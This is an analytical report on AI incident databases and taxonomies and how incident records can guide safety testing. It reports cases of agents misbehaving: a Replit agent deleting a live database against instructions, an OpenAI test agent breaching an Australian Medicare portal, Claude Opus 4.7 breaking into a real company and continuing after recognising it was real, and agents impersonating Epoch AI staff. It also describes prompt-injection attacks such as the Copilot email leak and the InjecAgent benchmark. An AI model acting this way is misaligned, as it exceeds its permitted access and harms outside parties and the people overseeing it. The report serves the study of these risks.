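The main objection to the stronger version is that the sample contains only fielded systems. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Height, for instance, matters a lot in basketball, but it predicts performance less well among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. Suppose the correlation between capability and harm were 0.7 across all present and future systems, and capability varied only 30% as much among fielded systems. If the relationship were a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among fielded systems would be about 0.28, which would look weak to somebody who saw only those systems.

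These figures are hypothetical, and deployed systems already vary widely, from scheduling software to large language models. But none of the incidents can show what happens with systems more capable than any in public use.

The number of incidents also depends on how much people use each kind of system. Simple algorithms have made decisions about millions of people for many years, so they could account for most incidents even if each use were quite safe.

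The finding is a good reason to test simple systems, because they have already done serious damage, but it doesn't justify expecting much more capable systems to be no more dangerous.

Hoffmann expects new capabilities to bring new ways of failing, and new uses and methods of attack to cause new harms. She proposes tracking incidents more thoroughly, which she believes would let people identify new risks as they emerge and adapt more quickly. She wants governments to make reporting mandatory and to collect details about the systems involved.

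Better tracking could shorten the steps that follow the first harm, though not those that come before it. This helps more when the harm grows gradually. AI image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents involving pornographic images surged only after "nudify" apps became widely available. In a case like that, testers who acted on the first few reports could have been ready before most of the harm occurred. If the first case were a catastrophe, they would have no earlier reports to act on.

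### Failures without an attacker

*The Agent Incident Registry*, published in September 2026, provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on invented tests. It covers agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers, email accounts and databases. A search of 17 kinds of source found 602 candidate events, which came to 487 records after duplicates were merged. Each record must have a source and a quotation that supports it.

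The registry distinguishes realised harm, which a real party suffered, from demonstrations that harm is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry counts this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, but there was no evidence that any customer had lost data, so the registry lists it as a demonstration.

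| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The compilers then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions an attacker has hidden in material they read. Its designers produced 1,054 cases by pairing each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent with each of 62 things that an attacker might want. Every case depends on a hidden instruction, so an eighteenth tool would add 62 cases without adding a new kind of failure.

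An attack surface is a part or type of system through which something can go wrong, such as a browser agent or an agent's stored memory. The registry uses twelve, and InjecAgent's 1,054 cases correspond to three of them: workplace assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None of these cases could reproduce the 92 failures that had no attacker, such as those in which agents ran destructive commands or published material nobody had asked them to publish.

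This counts against tests based on imagined scenarios because it shows how a designer's starting assumption can limit even a large set of tests. Someone who starts by asking what an attacker would do can write hundreds of attacks without ever asking what the agent would do if left alone with an ordinary task. Following the Replit case, a tester could give an agent a routine coding job, access to a copy of a database and an instruction not to change it, then check whether the data are still there. The registry suggests varying the workload, the agent's permissions and the way it recovers from errors, without any hostile input.

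The comparison is less damaging to InjecAgent than it first appears, because only 38 of the 92 failures involved a generative AI system that itself took the harmful action. Of those 38, 34 caused actual harm. Most of the other 54 involved autonomous machines, which InjecAgent was never meant to cover. It was built to test one type of attack, and a narrow benchmark is a problem mainly when people treat it as a complete safety test. The compilers' employer also sells agent-security products, so it has an interest in gaps in existing tests.

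But other benchmarks have a similar weakness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and finds that the field relies too heavily on scenarios that outsiders impose or that arise through interaction, and that counting the risks a benchmark covers can overstate how deeply it tests them.

A threat modeller could easily ask what happens if an agent with database access makes a mistake, so the audit does not show that desk-based methods are bound to fail. Incident records would not have solved every problem in 2024 either, because the Replit deletion had not happened yet. The records later offered a way to check the designers' assumptions, and designers can use them for this even if they also invent their own tests.

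### Deciding which risks come first

Incident records can also influence how testers divide their time. In an early count by the AI Incident Database, only 24% of incidents concerned physical health and safety, which established methods such as laboratory tests and independent certification are equipped to handle. More than half involved harm to social and political systems, psychology or civil liberties. Testers who copied the practices of older industries would therefore have focused on a minority of the recorded problems.

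Ranking risks by the number of incidents is much less reliable, because the counts also reflect how widely people use each system and how readily they report its failures. Harm rates in the registry are also hard to interpret. Among its records of generative systems that took some action, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems involved realised harm, compared with 8% for assistants. This difference does not by itself show that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous.

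But most of the assistant records are demonstrations or reports of vulnerabilities, which seldom involve victims. When the compilers adjusted the full set of records to give every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42%. Even the adjusted figures describe what people disclosed, and the compilers say the number of records should not determine what testers do first.

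Abraham and colleagues describe how quickly a claim based on incidents can gain authority. An AIID blog post stated that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian attributed a similar claim to a "study" in a headline. The researchers propose instead that experts combine incident data with their own knowledge to place each harm in one of six phases, from no recorded occurrence, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. That would give testers a rough order of priority without treating the counts as precise. It also brings back some of the personal judgement that incident records were supposed to limit.

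### How much to act on harms that have not happened

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with policy, but their position overlaps with the case for incident-based testing. They expect AI to spread slowly through important work, as electricity did, which would give people time to learn from failures. They think approaches that rely on analysing risks before deployment suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to determine in advance. They prefer to improve society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, partly by requiring companies to report adverse events.

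They call a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its developers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could help settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before taking more measurements. So they want more research into such risks, but they oppose drastic restrictions based on them.

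Narayanan and Kapoor call AIID valuable, but they share the concern about its reliance on news and would like more research into how people actually use AI to cause harm.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already occurred. This standard is reasonable for banning a product, but it has much less force against testing for a harm that has not happened, because a test takes some time and money without stopping anyone from using the product. The paper also accepts that attackers do not have to wait for the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology.

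The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the idea that people can identify a category of speculative risks and give it low priority, and it does not expect advanced AI to spread slowly. The speed of adoption matters a great deal for testing. If a new capability takes ten years to reach most hospitals, testers can learn from failures at the first few to adopt it. If it reaches most of them within months, or criminals adopt it on the day of release, widespread harm could occur before anyone has turned the first incidents into tests.

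## What the records contain and how late they are

Most incident records concern fraud, unreliable systems and discrimination. Very few concern the dangers specialists rank highest, and lag is only one of the reasons.

### What fills the records

The MIT AI Incident Tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents from AIID, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The largest of the tracker's seven risk domains is malicious actors, followed by AI system failures and limitations. The Initiative puts the vast majority of malicious-actor incidents in one subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Its broad definition also covers plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual images.

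An earlier run of the classifier covered 988 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for the five largest domains, and the combined count for the other two is the remainder.

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share | Largest subdomain |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (193) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% | Lack of capability or robustness (253) |
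| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (115) |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% | False or misleading information (105) |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% | – |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | 4% | – |

By the time of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, malicious-actor incidents had grown to 35% of the total and system failures had fallen to 22%. Of the 426 malicious-actor incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or manipulation. These figures imply about 1,200 incidents in total, so the fraud, scams and manipulation subdomain had grown from roughly 20% of the records to 27%. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents from 2025 alone.

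Much of the growth comes from synthetic media. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that fraud's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by unreliable systems fell. So the records do reflect new technology once enough people use it to cause harm. A bank testing its defences against cloned voices, for example, can find plenty of real cases to copy.

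A team testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon would find almost no relevant incidents in these records. In the run of 988 incidents, 253 of the 261 in the system-safety domain concerned a lack of capability or robustness. That leaves eight for the domain's other subdomains, which cover AI systems pursuing their own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare. Even if all eight concerned dangerous capabilities or systems pursuing their own goals, they would be only 0.8% of the records. The same subtraction in the malicious-actors domain leaves six incidents, or 0.6%, for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Later figures may differ, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* describes a similar pattern, in which cyberattacks are few and the overwhelming majority of system failures are due to a lack of capability or robustness.

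Experts asked about the near future give a very different ranking. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, presents the judgements of more than 270 specialists on which risks could do the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030. Their top three were:

- the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm;
- AI systems with dangerous capabilities;
- competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety.

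The experts estimate a 30% to 50% chance that each risk leads to a severe or worse outcome. On their scale, "severe" includes large-scale loss of life or financial losses above $100 million. The first two risks are nearly absent from the records. The third belongs to the socioeconomic and environmental domain, where the tracker's earlier timeline shows at most three incidents in any year.

One would expect this mismatch if the records lag behind capabilities, but also if the experts were too pessimistic. The estimates and the records could both be accurate, since the estimates run to 2030 and the records cover only the past.

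### Why a category can be nearly empty

Some categories are hard to fill because of how researchers define them. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" describes a property of a system, whereas an incident is an event. If somebody uses a model's hacking skills to break into a company, an annotator could reasonably call the incident a cyberattack. The MIT AI Risk Repository explains that the tracker's software has to choose one subdomain for each incident, so an incident with that label would not be counted under dangerous capabilities.

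The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group linked to the Chinese state had reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets. The agent reportedly carried out 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing passwords. The case is both a cyberattack and evidence of a dangerous capability, so a tester who searched under only one of those headings could miss it.

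A rule about what counts as an incident can also keep a category small. Only 22 of the 988 incidents (2%) took place before deployment, and the proportion has stayed at about 2% in later versions of the tracker. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms that deployed systems cause in the real world, so the low figure does not show that development is safe.

Other harms are missing because nobody has looked for them in the right place or language. While preparing the records for May to July 2026, Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, so he searched the local press, working backwards in time. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new records came from Kosovo, some of them about videos posted the previous year. The events had been public all along, so new capabilities did not cause this gap, and more searching closed it.

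Some harm never takes the form of an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the tracker, which rates the severity of individual events, cannot capture harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. The Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Data centres use large amounts of energy, but the resulting damage has no particular date for an editor to record. Waiting longer for incident reports will not help researchers study such harms. Employment statistics and electricity meter readings are better sources.

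If a category is only lagging, it should begin to fill once more people use the capability. Incidents involving autonomous systems roughly follow this pattern. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* showed that the number of incidents attributed to fully autonomous systems had fallen every year since 2022. In Atherton's list for May to July 2026, 11 of the 148 new records concerned AI agents or AI-assisted cyberattacks. At least ten cases between incident 1604, recorded in July, and incident 1828, recorded by mid-November, arose while somebody was testing a model, and in most of these an agent reached systems or websites outside the test.

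These recent cases support the argument for a lag but do not measure it precisely, because some of the increase came from developers becoming more willing to publish such failures in 2026. The earlier decline may also have been misleading, since more deepfake scams does not mean that autonomous systems had become safer.

### What a faster record adds

Social media offers a way around journalists and database editors. Rowe and colleagues, a team from Google and the University of Edinburgh, built a set of harm categories directly from what Reddit users had written:

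1. The researchers labelled several hundred posts by hand and used them to refine instructions for a Google language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.
2. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of posts about harm from AI. The model searched 5.7 million posts from these forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and kept 575,000.
3. The model summarised the harm in each post and extracted short descriptions such as "API token leaks". It produced 1.6 million of these descriptions and merged them, 200 at a time, into 43,000.
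4. The researchers gave the model the 20,000 descriptions that covered the most posts. It arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without seeing any existing taxonomy.
5. The model then assigned each post to one or more of the categories.

Rowe and colleagues checked 50 of the posts that the model had kept and found that 70% concerned harm from AI. If that rate holds for the full collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about harm from AI. They accepted this because they wanted to miss as few harms as possible. In their check, the filter found 97% of the relevant posts. Many of the complaints were also minor. The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, often alongside another harm.

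Two researchers then compared the results with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The Reddit categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. The Reddit taxonomy included cyberattacks but did not explicitly include weapons development. Some posts discussed the missing or partly covered themes, but too few for the model to create separate categories for them.

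In other areas the Reddit taxonomy was more detailed. It divided privacy into leaks of personal information, leaks of company secrets, the use of people's data for training without consent, and surveillance. Each suggests a different test. A tester looking for leaks of company secrets could plant a fake password in one customer's session and check whether it appears in another's, but that wouldn't show whether an opt-out setting works. The model also created categories for unfair pay algorithms in gig work and for grief over discontinued companions, which the researchers could not find in the MIT taxonomy.

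The posts appeared quickly. Those about grief surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Posts about agents that acted without permission rose steeply in early 2026, after tools such as OpenClaw gave more people agents that could operate their computers. AIID was slower to record at least one such case. An OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails on 23 February 2026, but AIID's editors apparently did not add the incident until June or later, judging by its place in the numbering.

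The study by Rowe and colleagues shows that people complained within days, which is a weaker finding than its conclusion that the method shortens the detection of harm from months to days. The researchers chose the forums using posts from May and June 2026, and the model built the categories from all 18 months of data. A better test would be to give the method only the posts available in mid-August 2025 and check whether it produces a category for grief over lost companions.

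Even if people's experiences were recorded instantly, the record would leave out harms they had not experienced. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing. People without access to a model that could help design a weapon have no experience of using one to report, and anyone who had used one to design a weapon would have good reason not to report it.

The study's design also removes some early warnings. Its filter kept posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed distress, so it would exclude a calm, well-argued warning about a future attack but could include a frightened post on the same subject as a case of anxiety. The researchers later kept only the 20,000 most common descriptions and dropped the 23,000 rarest. These choices make sense for a study of everyday harm, but a new danger is likely to start out hypothetical or rare.

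### From the first act to disclosure

The Agent Incident Ledger, compiled by a security vendor, gives a rough idea of how long incidents involving AI agents stay out of public view. It covers 59 incidents, with a median of 70 days between the first act and disclosure and a maximum of 329 days.

The vendor has a commercial interest in the subject, and 59 incidents is a small number. More importantly, a list of disclosed incidents can't include any that remain secret, which makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 incidents happened every month for a year, and half became public after one month and half after ten. At the end of the year, a complete list of public incidents would contain 550 of the quick disclosures but only 100 of the slow ones. About 85% of the listed incidents would have come out within a month, although the true figure is 50%. The bias is worse when incidents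 are becoming more frequent, because a larger share of them are too recent to have been disclosed slowly.

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows where delays can occur. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then found a way to make the server behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, carry out its instructions without a password.

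The agent retrieved files that were not public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that these included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
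| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach | 97 |

Most of these dates come from emails and text messages later tabled in parliament. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* has one more day between the breach and the email because it uses the US date of the breach, 18 June.

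More than half of the delay may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew of the breach. The company found it only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. It notified the agency 29 days later and attributed that wait to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the message to a mailbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

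The case also shows that the chain of delays does not always begin with a product's release, because an unreleased capability can cause a public incident. OpenAI had not released this agent, but it affected an outside organisation because its test was connected to the internet. The public learned of the incident only because OpenAI searched its own logs and told the agency what it had found.

Editors do not always add an incident to a database soon after it is disclosed. Among incidents 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's list for May to July 2026, 119 have a date of occurrence, and 47 of those happened before 2026. At least 39% of the dated incidents were thus four months old or more when editors added them. One was a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which editors added almost five years later.

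This figure probably overstates the usual delay, because Atherton was deliberately working through older material. Nine of the same records are in his agents and cybersecurity group, and only one of those is dated before 2026. Editors may add incidents involving new technology faster than other kinds, but nine cases are too few to show this with confidence.

Recorded incident dates can hide delay. The company Serviceaide exposed medical records from an AI system between September and November 2024, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) uses 9 May 2025 as the incident date because the company reported the exposure to the US government that day. Measuring delay from that date would miss the preceding 232 days. AIID also gives 30 July 2026 as the date of three incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which suggests that it is using the date of disclosure. Measuring lag would require separate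 dates for the first harmful act, its discovery, its disclosure and its entry into the database.

### When the categories changed

A database can add new incidents without changing its categories, and the main taxonomies have been revised much less often than incidents have been added. The AI Incident Database's blog archive shows when the database's earliest changes were made. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists August 2024 as the date of its first release, and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that became the tracker.

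| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | AIID introduced its first taxonomy, developed by CSET |
| December 2022 | AIID distinguished incidents from issues and variants |
| 2023 | CSET published its framework of tangible and intangible harm |
| August 2024 | MIT released the first version of its risk repository |
| April 2025 | Mylius applied the MIT taxonomies, and a severity scale based on CSET's harm types, to all of AIID's incidents |
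| Between July and early December 2026 | The MIT tracker added three harm types to the ten based on CSET's |

The last change is the most useful for measuring lag. The three additions were psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker's 30 June 2026 update still used ten types, so the change must have come later.

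In January 2024, AIID's blog surveyed the previous year's incidents involving deepfakes and child safety and noted an increase in AI-generated material. The tracker did not give child sexual exploitation its own harm type until at least 29 months later, a delay more than 12 times as long as the Agent Incident Ledger's median for disclosure.

MIT's definition of toxic content already mentioned child sexual abuse material, so a careful tester could have found it there. The new harm type lets the tracker rate such abuse separately, which could make its severity easier to see. The twenty-nine-month figure therefore measures how long the problem lacked a separate harm type, and testers may have been working on it for much of that time.

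CSET's early taxonomy, preserved on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, already had a category for psychological harm, and annotators had assigned 18 incidents to it. Hoffmann and Frase did not include it among the common categories they proposed in 2023. The tracker's designers therefore restored a category that earlier researchers had used, so new technology cannot explain its absence from the ten harm types.

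By December 2025, MIT's risk taxonomy had also gained a 24th subdomain, which the version on AIID's website lacks. Judging by Thompson's slides, it covers risks from several AI systems interacting. The repository collects risks from published research, so its compilers could add this subdomain without waiting for a particular number of incidents.

None of these dates is enough to measure the whole lag. A taxonomy's publication date does not show when anyone started using it in tests, and many capabilities have no clear starting date.

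### How much capabilities grow during the delay

A delay of a few months matters more if AI systems are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it can complete half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The growth during a delay is then:

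growth = 2^(delay in days ÷ 110)

Over the Agent Incident Ledger's median delay of 70 days, the time horizon goes through about 0.64 doublings, growing by a factor of 1.6. Over the longest delay, 329 days, it doubles almost exactly three times.

| Delay | Days | Growth in time horizon | A 10-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median in the Agent Incident Ledger | 70 | 1.6 times | 16 hours |
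| Medicare breach to public announcement | 97 | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| Longest in the Agent Incident Ledger | 329 | 8 times | 80 hours |

By the time the public hears about an incident, the best models may be able to complete noticeably longer tasks than the model that caused it could. A tester who recreates the incident should run it on current models as well as the original, because a newer model might keep looking for another way in after the original would have given up, perhaps after an hour.

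The calculation assumes steady growth, but capabilities jump when developers finish new models. It also compares the most capable models at two dates, though many organisations still use older or cheaper ones.

More importantly, a time horizon measures capability, not harm. An eightfold increase doesn't mean eight times as many incidents or eight times as much damage, because those depend on how people use the models, what access they give the models and how well the safeguards work. It also doesn't show that a new kind of harm has appeared, because a model with a longer time horizon could commit the same fraud more efficiently.

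## Whether new capabilities bring new kinds of harm

The lag in harm categories matters less if new capabilities mostly cause familiar harms in new ways, because researchers can then use the categories they already have. For example, testers may not need a new category for a more capable model that only commits an old kind of fraud more efficiently. How often existing categories are enough depends on whether they are defined by the damage or by how it came about.

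### Why categories of damage last

People lost money, suffered injuries and had their rights violated long before computers existed. Victims of a cloned-voice scam lose money, as victims of a forged cheque do, so the category "financial loss" covers both.

Recent changes to the lists support this view. In 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative added three harm types to its tracker, including psychological harm, and all three are much older than AI.

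Harm to AI systems themselves may be an exception, because if they can suffer, they are a new kind of victim. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind MIT's risk taxonomies, found this subject in only 3% of the frameworks it reviewed.

Categories of mechanism can last too. When Hoffmann checked CSET's six mechanisms against 200 random incidents, she kept the list at six. AIID had grown by more than 50% since the work began, so a random sample should have included at least 67 incidents added in that time. If none of those 67 needed a new mechanism, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if 4% of newer incidents needed one, a sample of that size would have about a 6.5% chance of missing them all. Also, some of the newly added incidents were old events.

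The six mechanisms probably still fit because they are defined so broadly. Almost any harm, intended or not, fits at least one of them, so they would probably still fit even if a new capability greatly changed how AI causes harm. Their continued fit is therefore only weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

A harm category can also remain in use without helping testers much. A fire brigade could record "fire damage" for a century, but an inspector who knew only that category would not think to ask how residents charge their electric bicycles.

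### One break-in under several schemes

AIID's incident 1627 is a good test case because it involves a recent capability and happened after the main schemes were created. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company and an outside firm, Irregular, were testing how well Claude Opus 4.7 could break into computer systems. The model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. It was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

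The fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company instead and broke in using basic techniques. It extracted login credentials and reached a database of several hundred rows of live data. In each run the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

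The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) lists 16 reports, but the details come mainly from Anthropic. News stories such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) rely on the company's blog post.

The schemes' definitions suggest the following labels, although another annotator could reasonably choose different ones.

| Scheme | Likely label | What a tester would learn |
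|---|---|---|
| CSET | Violation of privacy if the data concerned people, otherwise "Other" | A model can expose a company's data |
| GMF | Goal: finding security weaknesses. Technology: large language model. Possible failure: a task without clear limits | Check whether the model keeps to the limits of its task |
| MIT causal | Entity and intent open to dispute; before deployment | Harm can occur during testing, so check the test environment |
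| MIT domain | Several subdomains fit in part | Depends on the subdomain |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | AI failure, failure of human oversight and integration harm | Examine the set-up and supervision as well as the model |

CSET's definition of harm fits the case, since the AI system's behaviour led directly to a break-in at a real company. Its suggested categories fit less well, because nobody has reported a financial loss or damage to the company's systems, and it is not publicly known whether the database held personal information. Stealing confidential business records is an old offence, so the poor fit comes from how CSET drew up its list rather than from any change in technology.

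Whether the break-in counts as intentional under MIT's causal taxonomy depends on which entity is considered responsible. Slattery and colleagues define an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. If the AI is responsible, the break-in was arguably intentional, because the model was trying to get into the system it had found. It was unintentional if the people who set up the test are responsible, because they expected the model to stay inside a simulation. A third option, "Other", covers risks that arise from humans and AI interacting, and it may be the most accurate.

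The timing label is also disputable. Under MIT's definition, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, a system is deployed when end users, not just developers, are using it. That would place the incident before deployment, but the incident record names both Anthropic and Irregular as deployers.

The subdomains cause the most difficulty. An annotator could argue for at least six, and each would point a tester in a different direction.

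| MIT subdomain | Reason to choose it | Reason to doubt it | Question for a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise of privacy | The model obtained confidential data | The definition mostly concerns personal data | Does the model reveal private information? |
| AI system security vulnerabilities | The test environment had an unintended connection | The model exploited weaknesses in the company's own systems | Can an outsider attack the AI system? |
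| Cyberattacks and weapons | The model broke into a company | The heading belongs to the domain for malicious actors | Will the model help a criminal? |
| AI pursuing its own goals | The model continued after recognising a real target | Anthropic found no sign that it had a goal of its own | Will the model stop if its task would harm outsiders? |
| Dangerous capabilities | The model carried out the break-in itself | It used only basic techniques | How well-defended a target can the model break into? |
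| Lack of capability or robustness | The model misjudged what belonged to the exercise | It was capable enough to break in | Can the model tell real systems from simulated ones? |

The questions about stopping and about telling real systems from simulated ones come closest to what went wrong. A tester who received only the label "cyberattack" might never ask them. The MIT tracker's software has to choose a single subdomain, but the MIT AI Risk Repository suggests that a future version could score the relevance of every category, which would suit this incident better. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can reliably classify new risks with their taxonomies.

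Anthropic disclosed two other break-ins on the same day. A scheme based on damage would give them much the same label, but the models behaved quite differently. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases, but a tester would want to know about this difference.

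For the companies involved, old categories may have been good enough. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argues that the same controls stop human attackers and AI agents. Sophos sells security products, but the argument is plausible here because the model relied on common weaknesses. A security tester could have found them with a checklist written before AI agents existed.

The evaluation's designers faced a newer problem. The same mistake, leaving a machine connected to the internet, would probably have harmed nobody with an earlier model that could not carry out a break-in by itself. Anthropic says that a test containing only fictional scenarios may look low-risk, and now argues that developers should hold test environments to the same security standard as any other system their models run in. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of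 alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. That judgement favours Anthropic's model and does not fully account for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and carried on.

Incident 1627 caused a familiar kind of damage in a partly new way. An old category would work well enough for compiling statistics on data theft, but it would leave out how the incident happened, which is the most useful information for someone testing models.

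### Broad enough to last, narrow enough to use

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether researchers can design categories that cover every incident, don't overlap, and are specific enough to be informative. Slattery and colleagues found that many existing risk taxonomies aim for full coverage but let a risk fall into several categories, while others are simpler but leave risks out.

Dividing incidents into more categories makes trends harder to follow, because each category contains fewer incidents. If the MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents were spread evenly across its 24 subdomains, each would contain about 67. If they were spread across 538 categories, the number Li and colleagues found for coding-agent failures, each would contain about three. If these were yearly counts of independent events, chance would typically move a count of 67 by about eight, or 12%, and a count of three by nearly two, or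 58%. A tester would learn much more from the narrow categories about what to try, but a researcher could hardly tell whether any of those problems was becoming more common.

Revising the categories also makes years harder to compare. If a year has 40 incidents under "lack of capability or robustness" and annotators move ten of them to a new category, the old category appears to shrink by a quarter unless they relabel earlier years too.

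Language models make relabelling easier, and the MIT AI Risk Repository plans to reclassify all of AIID's incidents with a newer model and revised instructions. But relabelling can also create false trends. In the repository's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers across repeated runs 94% of the time on average. If 6% of the labels changed on a second run, 96 of the 1,600 incidents would change category, more than the average subdomain contains. Old reports may also omit facts needed to apply a new category, such as how many AI agents were involved.

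Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping the broad headings fixed and revising only the narrow ones beneath them. They can also label each incident by its damage, to follow trends, and by its mechanism, to design tests. Sidhu and colleagues see value in using several taxonomies at once because each helps answer a different question.

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) also tag each incident with the organisations and systems involved. The database's *AI evaluation organizations* page groups incident 1627 with other cases that arose during testing. In one from October 2026, agents given an impossible task probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated employees to ask for information. Epoch reported that the agents had not accessed anything private.

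Editors can add a tag like this without changing the totals in any taxonomy. The tag helps a tester find similar cases quickly, but it identifies who was involved rather than what went wrong.

### What the multi-agent category added

Researchers sometimes decide that existing risk categories are not enough. In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Repository team said it hoped to make a major revision in 2025 that could add or remove categories. By December 2025, the team had added a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which covers harm that arises from how AI agents interact, either because of their incentives or because of how people have connected them.

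*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) identifies three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars each wait for the other to move. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others, as when pricing agents from rival shops settle on high prices. The paper also describes seven factors that can contribute to these failures, including pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others and gaps in what each agent knows.

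The damage is familiar here too, since customers lost money to price fixing long before AI. But MIT's older subdomains do not describe the cause well. Each pricing agent may work reliably and do what its owner wants, and nobody may have planned to cheat customers. An annotator could choose the subdomain on the unfair distribution of benefits, but a tester would learn little from it about how the prices rose.

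Hoffmann's mechanisms have the same limitation. Online marketplaces such as Coupang and Amazon India were accused of rigging their search results, and she classes these cases as harm by design. If pricing agents began to collude without being instructed to, her definitions would suggest integration harm, the label she gives to Starbucks' scheduling software. The label is reasonable, but it would not prompt a tester to run several agents together in a simulated market.

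Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe. Suppose a bank uses two agents to check payments, and each misses 10% of frauds. If they make mistakes independently, 1% of frauds get past both, but if they run on the same model and miss the same frauds, 10% do. Testing each agent alone would give the same results in both cases, so the bank would have to test them together to find the difference.

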